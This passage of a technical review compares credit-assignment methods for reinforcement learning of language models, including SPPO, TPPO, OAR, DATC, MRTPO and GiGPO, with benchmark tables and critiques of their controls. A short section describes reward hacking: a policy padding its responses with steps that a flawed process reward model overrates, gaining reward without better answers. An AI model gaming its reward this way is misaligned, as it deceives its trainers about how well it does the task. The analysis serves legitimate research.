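| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO, one response per prompt | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO with a 1.5B critic | not applicable | 58.56 |

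SPPO's lead over GRPO is a point or less, which could easily be noise. Its gain in speed is clearer, as it reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster by avoiding groups of eight. In the last row, a critic with about a fifth of the policy's parameters did as well as a full-sized one, so predicting a problem's difficulty appears to be much easier than valuing partial solutions.

Wang and colleagues overstate two of their explanations. The noise in SPPO's gradient grows with response length, as it does in GRPO, because the gradient sums the advantage's effect over every token. Their claim that SPPO's variance is independent of length is true only of the advantage itself, which is a single number between −1 and 1. They also criticise PPO's critic for a "tail effect", in which it distinguishes right from wrong responses only near the end, where the advantages vanish. The defect is that the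 critic fails to recognise a decisive step when it happens. Vanishing advantages are correct once the answer is settled, because the remaining tokens no longer affect the outcome.

The SPPO and VinePPO results are therefore compatible. A critic that learns nothing about individual steps adds computation and instability, and a baseline that uses less computation can replace it. The SPPO experiment isn't evidence against accurate step values, because neither PPO nor SPPO had them.

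### Rewards for individual steps

Instead of improving the critic, researchers can reward each step with the score of a process reward model. Early versions needed people to label steps as right or wrong. Later work, including *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), automates the scoring. Process reward models provide denser feedback, but they need either extra supervision or another model.

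Step rewards also carry a risk that a critic at $\lambda = 1$ does not, because an error in a step reward changes the objective itself. If the scorer overrates a certain kind of step, the policy gets more reward by writing more of them, even if the answer gets no better. Rewarding each step for the chance of success after it has the same flaw even with perfect scores, as the repeated "240 + 42" showed. Rewarding each step for the change in that chance prevents this padding only if the scores are accurate or the changes cancel over the whole response.

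Partly for this reason, Hu and colleagues chose a reward based only on the final answer. In preliminary experiments, they found more complicated reward functions unnecessary and open to exploitation. VinePPO avoids most of the problem because its step values come from the same checker that grades the final answer. A model can't raise those values without also raising its chance of passing the check.

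### Values implied by the policy

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, obtain token-level advantages without a critic, restarts or a step scorer. They start from a property of the KL-penalised objective. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under that objective and transitions are deterministic, then

$$r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t$$

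where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at that point. Apart from this correction, the amount by which training has made a token more likely equals the token's advantage. Kang and colleagues apply the formula to the policy during training, before it is optimal. They train it with two terms. The first is a value loss,

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t\Big) - (R - \bar R)\Big]^2$$

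where $\bar R$ is the average reward of the group. It pushes the implied advantages of a response to add up to the reward it earned above that average. The other term is a PPO-style update that uses each token's implied advantage.

The value loss still assigns uniform credit. Kang and colleagues treat the KL term as a constant when they differentiate, so every token's log-probability gets the same weight in the gradient. Differences between tokens come only from the PPO-style term, which further strengthens tokens that earlier updates have strengthened more than average. In this respect the policy acts as a critic, because it stores information from earlier episodes about similar tokens, but it may also amplify earlier mistakes.

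With Qwen3-4B-Base, VIMPO averaged 39.5 per cent over four mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 37.4. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, where VIMPO scored 20.8 per cent and GRPO 17.6. When Kang and colleagues randomly reversed a quarter of the training rewards, VIMPO's lead grew to 3.7 points after 200 steps. VIMPO learned more slowly with the value loss alone, without token-level advantages. But each result comes from a single run with one small model, and they did not compare VIMPO with PPO or VAPO. The results are encouraging, but they are not strong enough to separate the effect of better credit assignment from other effects of the new loss.

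### Critics in 2026

Several recent papers revisit the critic. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains it by classification instead of regression and leaves the policy's objective unchanged. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) questions whether an ordinary critic could represent the right values even with ideal training. An ordinary critic must compute each value in one pass through the network, which allows only a fixed number of sequential operations. The paper cites a family of problems in which computing the value is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. It proposes using a more expressive generative critic instead.

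Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SPPO, report the most informative of these experiments in *TPPO*. They first repeated the diagnosis of PPO's critic on longer responses. At nine points in each response, they estimated the true value from 128 completions and checked whether the critic predicted the direction of each change in value. It was right 50.3 per cent of the time at the start of training and 45.9 per cent at the end. In one response, the model wrongly concluded that an equation had only one solution, which cut the chance of success by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

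Their remedy changes how the critic computes its output. For a pass-or-fail reward, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} = \log \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

In the multiplication example, "240 + 48" lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.05, and the odds from 3 to 1/19, so the line is 57 times as common in attempts that fail as in those that succeed. TPPO's critic outputs one such increment at each token, adds up the increments so far and converts the total into a probability. It learns from the same final outcomes as an ordinary critic and needs no extra completions.

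The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. All the methods used the same training data and eight responses per prompt, each up to 8,192 tokens long.

| Method | Credit | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Uniform | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| SPPO | Uniform | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| PPO | Per token | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| VAPO | Per token | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| TPPO | Per token | 41.6 | 45.9 |

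The first four methods score close together on the 8B model, and VAPO does not repeat its earlier success on either model. Token-level credit clearly beats uniform credit only with the improved critic, which scores 6.2 and 7.4 points higher than GRPO on the two models. An ordinary critic trained with TPPO's loss also improved on PPO, but by less, so most of the gain came from adding up the increments.

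It is less clear that TPPO works by locating decisive steps. When the researchers trained both kinds of critic on responses from the same frozen policy, TPPO's critic correctly predicted the direction of change in value 52.7 per cent of the time, and the old one 50.7. Many true changes are tiny, which pulls the scores towards 50, but counting only the clearer changes raised them only to 53.9 and 51.1. TPPO's critic also estimated the level of each value more accurately throughout the response. At $\lambda = 1$, which PPO uses for this kind of training, an advantage depends on that level and not on the next change. The better results may therefore come mainly from a less noisy baseline.

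The critic-free runs may also have been weak. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 25.8 per cent with TPPO and 19.7 per cent with GRPO. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a Qwen3-8B model reached 31.4 per cent with GRPO and did better with the Optimal Token Baseline, which also has no critic. The training data and evaluation differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but comparing TPPO with that baseline would be a harder test than comparing it with ordinary GRPO.

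TPPO's gains did hold on problems newer than the models. On AIME 2026, held after Qwen3's release, the 8B model scored 20.5 per cent with TPPO, 11.3 with PPO and 9.4 with GRPO. Starting from the already post-trained Qwen3-4B and using one response per prompt, TPPO reached 60.8 per cent on AIME 2024, 47.5 on AIME 2025 and 44.2 on AIME 2026, while PPO reached 44.2, 35.0 and 34.2. The 4-billion-parameter model matched the AIME 2024 score that VAPO achieved with 32 billion parameters in 2025, although it had a stronger start. These scores help compare training methods on small open models, but they don't show what the strongest models can do.

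## Token-level credit methods and their controls

Training a critic or restarting from partial responses takes a lot of compute. Many papers from 2026 use less by keeping GRPO's outcome reward and multiplying each token's advantage by a weight. The weights come from the model's own predictions, a reward model or a reference answer. Most methods keep the average weight in a response at 1, so one token gains credit only if others lose it. These methods often beat GRPO by one to three points. We can attribute those gains to better credit assignment only if we know how well training works with equally uneven weights on the wrong tokens.

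### What each control can show

A random-weight control draws each token's weight at random. A shuffled control computes the method's real weights and then permutes them among the tokens of the same response, so the weights stay just as uneven but no longer match the tokens they were computed for.

Suppose a method gives three tokens weights of 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. After shuffling, each token's expected weight is 1, so the expected update is the same as GRPO's. But the average squared weight is 1.53, so if the tokens' contributions are independent, the noise from tokens that don't affect the reward grows by about 53 per cent. Random weights between 0 and 1 increase this noise by a third relative to the signal.

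Both controls therefore amount to GRPO with added noise, and should score about the same as GRPO or slightly worse. If a method reliably beats its shuffled version, the placement of its weights helps. The weights may still just follow entropy or favour certain kinds of words, rather than identify the tokens that led to the reward. A stricter test would compare the method with entropy weights, or shuffle its weights only among tokens of similar entropy.

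Besides these controls, a token-level method needs a fair comparison with GRPO. Both methods need several training runs with different random seeds and the same generation budget, since extra responses also reduce noise. GRPO also needs as much tuning as the new method. Keeping each prompt's responses in the same small batch, as Cheng and colleagues did, can improve GRPO by as much as many token-level methods do.

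### Weights from the model's own answer

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang et al., 2026) includes a random-weight control. Its method, OAR, measures how much each token influences the model's final answer. The more accurate version, OAR-P, replaces one token at a time with a blank and computes the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the answer before and after the replacement. OAR-G approximates this by adding a little noise to the input and calculating every token's influence in one backward pass. Both versions then reduce the weights of tokens whose influence is below a threshold, increase the weights of those above it, and rescale all the weights to average 1.

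Li and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics, with eight responses per prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per response. The table shows average scores over their benchmarks. For the two larger models, the average includes some scores that count a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
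| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy weights | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

Random token weights did no better than GRPO, as expected. Weighting tokens by entropy, which doesn't measure their effect on the answer, achieved about a quarter to three-fifths of OAR-P's gain. OAR-P scored 0.8 to 1.6 points higher than entropy weighting, but the scores have no error bars.

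OAR's weights also depend heavily on the threshold. Li and colleagues tested four settings of OAR-G on Qwen2.5-7B, and three did worse than GRPO. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, GRPO scored 75.8 per cent. OAR-G scored 78.1 with a threshold of 0.3, but 74.2 with 0.7, 70.1 when it only reduced weights, and 61.3 when it only increased them, in a run that was unstable. The main experiments used a threshold of 0.4, close to the best of these settings.

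Influence on the answer also differs from credit. OAR-P leaves the rest of the response in place when it blanks a token. If a model has already written "282" on the third line of the multiplication example, blanking the "42" on the second line may barely change the predicted answer, even though the second line decided the result. To check for this, Li and colleagues replaced tokens in correct responses with the model's second choice, let the model finish, and noted which replacements made the answer wrong. In a sample of 500 responses, both versions of OAR ranked these decisive tokens higher than entropy did.

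The extra computation made the update phase 1.4 times as long for OAR-G and 4.2 times as long for OAR-P. This excludes the time spent generating responses, so total training time should grow by a smaller factor.

### Weights from a reward model's gradient

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model's gradient to decide which tokens should get GRPO's strongest updates. The gradient shows how a small change to each input token would raise or lower the reward model's score.

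Their method, DATC, starts with the numbers from which the policy calculates its token probabilities. From the reward model's gradient it computes $g_t$, the direction in which these numbers should move at position $t$ to raise the score. A second vector, $k_t$, is the direction that makes the token the model actually wrote more likely. Their inner product, $d_t = \langle g_t, k_t \rangle$, is positive if making that token more likely should raise the score. With $A$ as the response's advantage and $T$ as its length, the weight is

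$$w_t = T\, \frac{\exp(A\, d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s} \exp(A\, d_s/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how evenly DATC spreads the weights. Suppose $A\,d_t/\tau$ is 1, 0 and −1 for three tokens. The weights are then 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. In a response that scored below average, $A$ is negative, so the largest weight goes to the token whose suppression should help most. The main experiments limit any weight to 4.

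Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions. The table shows results for the base version of Qwen3-14B after light fine-tuning. The last two columns show win rates as percentages.

| Method | Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC, shuffled weights | 10.73 | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| DATC, without direction | −4.02 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

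This is the clearest result from a shuffled control among these papers. Shuffling removed the whole gain, so the placement of the weights matters. The weights in the last row depend on the lengths of $g_t$ and $k_t$ but not on whether they point the same way. Training with those weights left the model far worse than before reinforcement learning, when its reward was 3.75. Badly chosen weights can therefore do much more harm than uniform credit.

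DATC's gains were smaller on models that had already had instruction training. On the instruct version of Qwen3-14B, it raised AlpacaEval from 72.8 to 73.7 per cent and Arena-Hard from 73.6 to 74.9. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation across DATC's three training runs. The instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B gained more, from 21.6 to 27.1 per cent on AlpacaEval. Hu and colleagues report no spread for GRPO, but the 12-point gain on the base Qwen model is about 11 times DATC's standard deviation and is unlikely to be due to chance.

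DATC needed only 5.7 to 9.1 per cent more GPU time than GRPO for the same number of responses. However, the policy and the reward model must use the same vocabulary. DATC also relies on the reward model more than GRPO does, because it uses the reward model's sensitivity to small changes as well as its overall score.

### Several rewards for one response

Uniform credit mixes unrelated signals when a response earns several rewards. A model that writes SQL database queries, for example, may get separate rewards for using the required format, for writing a query that runs and for returning the right result. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, standardises each reward separately but then gives every token the sum, so a wrong column name can receive positive credit because the format was correct.

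Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, propose MRTPO, which distributes each reward separately. For each reward, the model rereads its own response twice, once with all the checkers' information in the prompt and once without the information behind that reward. This information might be the format rules, an error message or the reference query. The more a token's predicted distribution changes, the more relevant it is to that reward. If $q_{k,t}$ measures this change for reward $k$ and $\bar q_k$ is its average over the response, the weight is

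$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

with $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose a response has just two tokens, a correct format tag and a wrong column name. Its advantage is +1.0 for format and −0.6 for the result. GDPO gives both tokens +0.4. If each reward is relevant to only one token, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and MRTPO gives the tag +1.2 and the column name −0.4, before final rescaling and a cap on how much credit can move.

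If a token has no effect on a reward, removing that reward's credit from the token removes noise without biasing the expected gradient. Token weights are therefore safer for a format rule, which depends on a few tags, than for a query's result, which may depend on all the reasoning before it.

Zhai and colleagues report averages over several training runs. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct over six sets of database questions.

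| Method | Average accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.93 |
| GDPO | 71.55 |
| MRTPO | 73.15 |
| MRTPO, one set of weights for all rewards | 72.56 |
| MRTPO, shuffled weights | 71.03 |

MRTPO's lead over GDPO is large compared with the standard deviations across runs (0.19 and 0.27). Shuffling again removed the gain. Using a single set of weights for all the rewards kept about three-fifths of the gain, so finding the relevant tokens accounts for more of the improvement than separating the rewards does.

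In a task with two rewards where the model calls software tools, its final accuracy was close to GDPO's, but it learned the required format much sooner. After ten steps, the smaller of two models used that format in 97 per cent of test cases, compared with 2 per cent under GDPO and 4 per cent under GRPO.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with the number of rewards. They cite gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, after training with five to thirteen rewards per prompt. These are larger than the gains of 1.3 and 1.6 points on database questions with three rewards, but the average gains over all their instruction-following benchmarks were smaller, at 1.2 and 0.7 points. The trend therefore depends on which benchmark we choose. MRTPO's training steps took 10 to 20 per cent longer than GDPO's.

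### One response per prompt

Some methods that weight tokens also make a much larger change to training. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HP-RLVR, which generates one response per prompt, while the paper's GRPO runs generate eight. HP-RLVR compares the response's reward with the average reward of all earlier responses. The model then processes the response again, this time with access to the text that followed each token and the final result. A token gets more credit if this information changes the model's prediction at that point.

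The table compares Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics, programming and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Each cell gives GRPO's score, HP-RLVR's score and the ratio of their training times. A ratio above 1 means HP-RLVR trained faster.

| Task | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 37.8, 38.9, 0.66 | 60.1, 62.3, 1.40 | 63.1, 65.7, 1.21 |
| Programming | 25.8, 25.1, 1.48 | 37.3, 37.2, 1.45 | 40.7, 38.9, 1.46 |
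| ALFWorld | 38.7, 30.6, 3.23 | 68.2, 61.7, 3.13 | 65.3, 62.5, 2.30 |

For the 8B model, HP-RLVR trained 1.21 to 2.30 times faster than GRPO with broadly comparable accuracy. HP-RLVR did better in mathematics, while GRPO did better in programming and ALFWorld. Accuracy was less comparable for the smaller models, where GRPO led by 6.5 to 8 points on ALFWorld. With the smallest model, HP-RLVR also trained more slowly than GRPO in mathematics. Each method had only one training run, and the scores come from the best of four checkpoints.

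HP-RLVR's speed comes from generating fewer responses, not from the token weights. Generation took 73 per cent of the time in one of the GRPO runs. Using a single response per prompt also avoids groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. Such groups made up 48 per cent of those recorded in that run. Chen and colleagues note that testing the weights would require a matched run with every weight set to 1. SPPO also uses one response per prompt, and it trained faster than GRPO while giving every token the same credit, so HP-RLVR's speed is not evidence that finer credit helps.

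### Teachers that score every token

Distillation replaces the outcome reward with feedback on each token. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained, called the student, writes a response, and a stronger model, the teacher, gives its own probability for each of the student's tokens. In one version, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \log P_T(y_t) - \log P_S(y_t)$$

where $P_T$ is the teacher's probability and $P_S$ the student's. In the multiplication example, the student writes the correct second line with probability 7/9 and the wrong one with probability 2/9. If a teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01, their advantages are +0.24 and −3.10. The student learns which line was wrong from a single response, before anyone checks the final answer.

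*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that distillation from a strong teacher can match or beat reinforcement learning with a checker. But the teacher must be a second model, usually larger, with the same vocabulary as the student. Self-distillation avoids this by using the student as its own teacher, with a reference solution or other extra information in the teacher's prompt.

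Because the teacher's predictions depend on a reference solution that the student can't see, the student can at best match the teacher's average predictions over all the reference solutions that the problem allows. Yang and colleagues show that training can't remove the remaining error, and that this error equals the information the reference solution provides about the next token. They argue that individual updates keep pushing the student towards particular solutions, even though these pushes average out in expectation.

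In their experiments, a self-distilled model referred to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. Such references became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 20 and then declined.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, RLSD, uses the checker to determine whether to reward or penalise a response, and the teacher only to adjust the size of each token's update. On five benchmarks that combine images and text, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct averaged 53.9 per cent with GRPO, 52.5 with self-distillation and 56.2 with RLSD.

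RLSD's settings make that gain surprising. It limits the teacher's weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 and mixes them with uniform credit. The teacher's share of the mix falls from one half to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. A token's advantage never differs from GRPO's by more than 10 per cent, and for the last 150 steps the two methods compute advantages identically. Early differences can compound, but attributing the 2.3-point gain to such a small change would require repeated runs and a random-weight control.

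A different team, He, Wu and Wang (2026), got the opposite result in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*. They trained two Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and compared several self-distillation methods with GRPO. Averaged over five benchmarks, RLSD scored 48.7 per cent against GRPO's 49.0 per cent with the 1.7B model, and 69.3 per cent against 71.2 per cent with the 4B model. Plain self-distillation scored below the starting model at both sizes.

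They also tested whether a self-teacher's feedback depends on correctness. For each of 400 responses, they told the model once that the response was correct and brilliant, and once that it was wrong and terrible. If the feedback tracked correctness, the token probabilities should have moved in opposite directions. Among tokens whose probabilities shifted clearly in both cases, 91 to 96 per cent moved in the same direction. The largest shifts were often on words like "Wait" and "But", while the probabilities of numbers and mathematical symbols barely changed. Tests with correct and incorrect reference solutions led to the same conclusion.

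He and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of the tokens that react most strongly, by at most 20 per cent before rescaling. This raised the average from 49.0 to 53.7 per cent with the 1.7B model and from 71.2 to 73.3 with the 4B model. But modestly increasing the same tokens' weights also improved on GRPO, so the gain can't come entirely from giving those tokens less credit. Training collapsed when the maximum reduction was half or more.

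### Finer grain or new information

OAR is the best test of finer-grained credit alone, because its weights come from the model's own predictions and use no outside information. It gained 1.9 to 2.4 points over GRPO. DATC and MRTPO have stronger controls, but both use information that the reward leaves out. DATC uses the reward model's gradient, and MRTPO uses error messages and reference queries. Their shuffled controls show that this information identifies useful tokens, but not that a method could find those tokens from the reward alone.

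In distillation, we could separate the effect of finer credit from the effect of the teacher's information by summing the teacher's feedback over a response and using the total as a single reward, credited equally to every token. The student would still learn from the same teacher, but without token-level credit. Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test in preference training and found that finer credit helped even though the information was the same.

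Such a test is harder for DATC. GRPO already uses the reward model's score for the whole response as its reward. DATC adds the gradient of that score, which describes changes to particular tokens and so has no obvious coarse version.

Results also depend on how a method uses the information. On database questions, Zhai and colleagues gave a self-distillation method complete reference solutions, including the reasoning. It averaged 59.0 per cent with their 3B model and 71.5 per cent with their 7B model. MRTPO had less information and reached 68.6 and 73.2 per cent.

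### What papers report

Most papers do not include controls this informative. Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment for language models and recorded what each reported.

| Reported item | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a matched method that uses one score per response | 40 |
| Ablation of the credit method | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| Added cost as a number | 21 |
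| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all of the 42 papers test their method with some part removed, but fewer than half compare methods with the model, data and budget fully matched. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with nine of the 27 on agents and multi-agent systems. Seven others repeated only the evaluation, which shows how much results vary when sampling answers from one trained model, but not how much they vary between training runs. The papers are not a random sample, and an unreported check doesn't mean that a method fails.

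Variation between training runs can be as large as the gains being measured. In Zhai and colleagues' database experiments, GDPO's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.27 points with the 7B model but 1.66 with the 3B model. With a standard deviation of 1.66, two single runs of the same method would typically differ by about two points.

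## Agents that act over many turns

Parts of the case for uniform credit are weaker when a model searches the web or edits a code repository. The environment's replies may be random, and some of its state may be hidden, such as a file the agent has not opened. Restarting may be impossible because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Episodes can also be far longer than a single response.

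When an agent receives unpredictable replies between turns, its task can no longer be treated as one choice among complete responses. Giving the same credit to every token the model wrote still produces an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and the remaining problem is that the estimate is noisy. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) explains that software computes the gradient only over the model's own tokens. The errors that Mishra and colleagues found in GRPO's turn-level advantages cancel out of the expected gradient.

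Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in single-turn reasoning. That estimate is based on the number of turns, but noise depends on how many uncertain choices the model makes. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a GRPO-trained coding agent that averaged 113.5 turns per problem but wrote only 29,447 tokens in them, about as many as a long solution in competition mathematics. Noise from the model's own sampling may therefore be no worse for this agent than for long reasoning.

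### One wrong call at turn 3

Suppose a customer-service agent has to cancel an order. At turn 3 it looks up the wrong customer. Over the next 40 turns it finds that customer's order, checks the refund rules and cancels the order without another mistake. The checker returns 0. If half the attempts in the group succeeded, GRPO assigns every token in all 43 turns an advantage of −1.

Suppose the chance of success was 0.60 before the wrong lookup in turn 3 and 0.02 after it. Turn 3 has a true advantage of −0.58, and the advantages of the 40 later turns add up to −0.02. Exact credit would remove most of the later turns' penalty, but it wouldn't reward them, because by then they could hardly affect the result. Under GRPO, their penalties cancel only over many episodes, as similar calls appear in successful ones.

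Because replies to the agent's actions can be random, changes in value partly reflect luck. If the agent looks up the right customer but the database times out, the value (the chance of success) might fall from 0.60 to 0.40 even though the agent chose well. A method that computes credit from recorded changes in value therefore also rewards or penalizes the agent for luck.

### What a comparison can identify

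Zhang proves two results about when experiments can reveal an action's credit. The first concerns restarts. Let $a$ be the action the agent took, and let $a'$ be an alternative drawn from a stated distribution $q$. We restore the same state before each action, let the same policy finish both episodes and compare the rewards:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{episode with } a) - R(\text{episode with } a')\big]$$

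The average difference over repeated pairs is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if both branches use the same time limit, checker and sources of randomness. If $q$ is the current policy and that policy also finishes the episodes, $\Delta$ is the advantage of $a$.

The restored state must include the text and everything else that affects the outcome, such as a changed database or a half-edited file. Of the 42 papers Zhang audited, 19 propose a mechanism for dealing with limited replay, and only 10 propose one for dealing with hidden state.

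The second result shows that text logs alone may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a server is idle half the time and busy half the time. The agent can see which on its screen, but the log omits the screen. The agent retries when the server is idle, waits when it is busy, and always succeeds. In one possible world, retrying would always work but waiting would fail on an idle server, so retrying has a success rate 0.5 higher on average. In another, waiting would always work but retrying would fail on a busy server, so retrying has a success rate 0.5 lower. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no analysis of the logs can determine even the sign of the credit for retrying.

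This result holds only if the agent's choice depends on something missing from the log. In ordinary training, the model bases its choice on the same text that the software records, and it samples that choice at random. Each choice is then a small randomised experiment, and the average reward after each action shows which is better, as long as the model tries both. The averages become misleading again when a method compares actions from different episodes and ignores part of what the model saw.

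### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Agents often return to the same web page or room, so actions taken there can be compared without restarts. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which collects all the actions taken from an identical state across a group of episodes. It compares the discounted reward that followed each action with the average for that state, and adds the result to the usual episode-level advantage.

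In one example from the GiGPO paper, an agent on a shop's results page clicks the second item, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. Another agent clicks "next page" on the same results and fails. GiGPO ranks the first item above the second and the second above "next page". The same success followed both item clicks, so the second item ranks lower only because its click came earlier and its reward is discounted more.

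The experiments used the household simulation ALFWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld: 1.5B, 7B | WebShop: 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4, 80.4 | 51.5, 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7, 75.5 | 52.1, 65.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8, 77.6 | 56.8, 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7, 90.8 | 65.0, 72.8 |

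GiGPO beat GRPO by a large margin, 6.7 to 13.9 points, and its extra calculation added about half a second to a six-minute training step. PPO did worst with the smaller model, despite its token-level credit. Part of GiGPO's gain may come from its discount, which favours quick success and is absent from the episode-level reward. The ablation can't isolate the discount's effect, because removing the step-level term also removes the discount.

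A separate group reran both methods with the 1.5B model and got similar results on ALFWorld, 75.8 per cent for GRPO and 85.5 for GiGPO (*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). But GiGPO depends on states recurring, and becomes GRPO if none do. In ALFWorld, more than 65 per cent of the state groups contained at least two actions, and early in training many of the repeats came from invalid actions and loops. Code repositories rarely return to an identical state, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Cui and colleagues measured 58.2 per cent for GRPO and 58.4 for GiGPO.

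Matching states also brings back the problem of missing information. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats two states as the same if the latest observation, such as a web page or an error message, matches exactly. But one agent may have reached that page after rejecting the best item. That agent is more likely to click "next page" and also more likely to fail, so the click gets less credit because of the earlier rejection.

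### Finding and testing decisive turns

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses restarts, but only at very few points. Its method, PROVER, works on groups of eight episodes in which one to three succeeded. A separate language model, the judge, reads the shortest successful episode and searches the failed ones for a recurring mistake. It then picks a segment of at most four turns in which the successful agent avoided or solved that problem.

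PROVER estimates how much credit the segment deserves by running new attempts instead of relying on the judge. It restores the environment just before and just after the segment, and the current policy finishes the episode eight times from each point. If two attempts succeed from before the segment and five from after it, the estimated advantage is $5/8 - 2/8 = 0.375$. When the estimate is positive, PROVER adds it to the episode's ordinary advantage for the tokens in the segment only, and otherwise it changes nothing. PROVER uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so with two successes in the original group, the ordinary advantage is 0.75 and the segment's tokens get 1.125.

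Keeping only positive estimates introduces a bias, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a segment that leaves the chance of success unchanged at 0.5 should earn no bonus. But when that chance is estimated from eight attempts on each side of the segment, the segment gets a positive estimate 40 per cent of the time, and its average bonus is about 0.10.

They trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Episodes could last up to 50 turns in ALFWorld, 15 in WebShop and 30 in SearchQA. Each table cell gives the 2B score, then the 4B score, in per cent.

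| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.1, 93.8 | 42.5, 45.7 | 35.6, 40.9 | 54.1, 60.1 |
| GRPO, equal number of rollouts | 84.1, 93.3 | 39.0, 44.9 | 37.8, 41.2 | 53.6, 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 85.8, 97.0 | 44.6, 40.9 | 36.2, 41.8 | 55.5, 59.9 |
| Fixed segments, tested by restarts | 75.9, 94.3 | 47.8, 47.5 | 27.7, 39.9 | 50.5, 60.6 |
| Judge's labels used as credit | 85.1, 95.3 | 39.2, 48.1 | 38.5, 43.5 | 54.3, 62.3 |
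| PROVER with random segments | not run, 94.0 | not run, 42.4 | not run, 42.8 | not run, 59.7 |
| PROVER | 90.8, 98.3 | 47.7, 47.9 | 39.8, 47.0 | 59.4, 64.4 |

PROVER beat GRPO by 2.1 to 8.7 points in all six comparisons with an equal number of rollouts. GRPO used groups of 8 to 12 episodes in these comparisons to match the extra episodes PROVER generates, but the two methods' running times were not matched. With the 4B model, PROVER's training steps took 10 per cent longer than GRPO's on ALFWorld and 62 per cent longer on SearchQA, and the judge cost another 4 to 11 cents per step.

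Choosing segments at random, then testing and crediting them in the same way, did no better on average than GRPO, so the judge's choice of segment seems to matter. But on SearchQA only 19.5 per cent of the random segments earned a bonus, compared with 62.5 per cent of the judge's, so random selection also gave less extra credit. A stricter control would give each bonus earned by the judge's segment to a random segment of the same episode instead.

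The reported spreads come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs. With the 2B model on WebShop, equal-rollout GRPO scored 3.5 points below ordinary GRPO despite having more data, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. PROVER's average lead of 4 to 6 points is more convincing than any single result.

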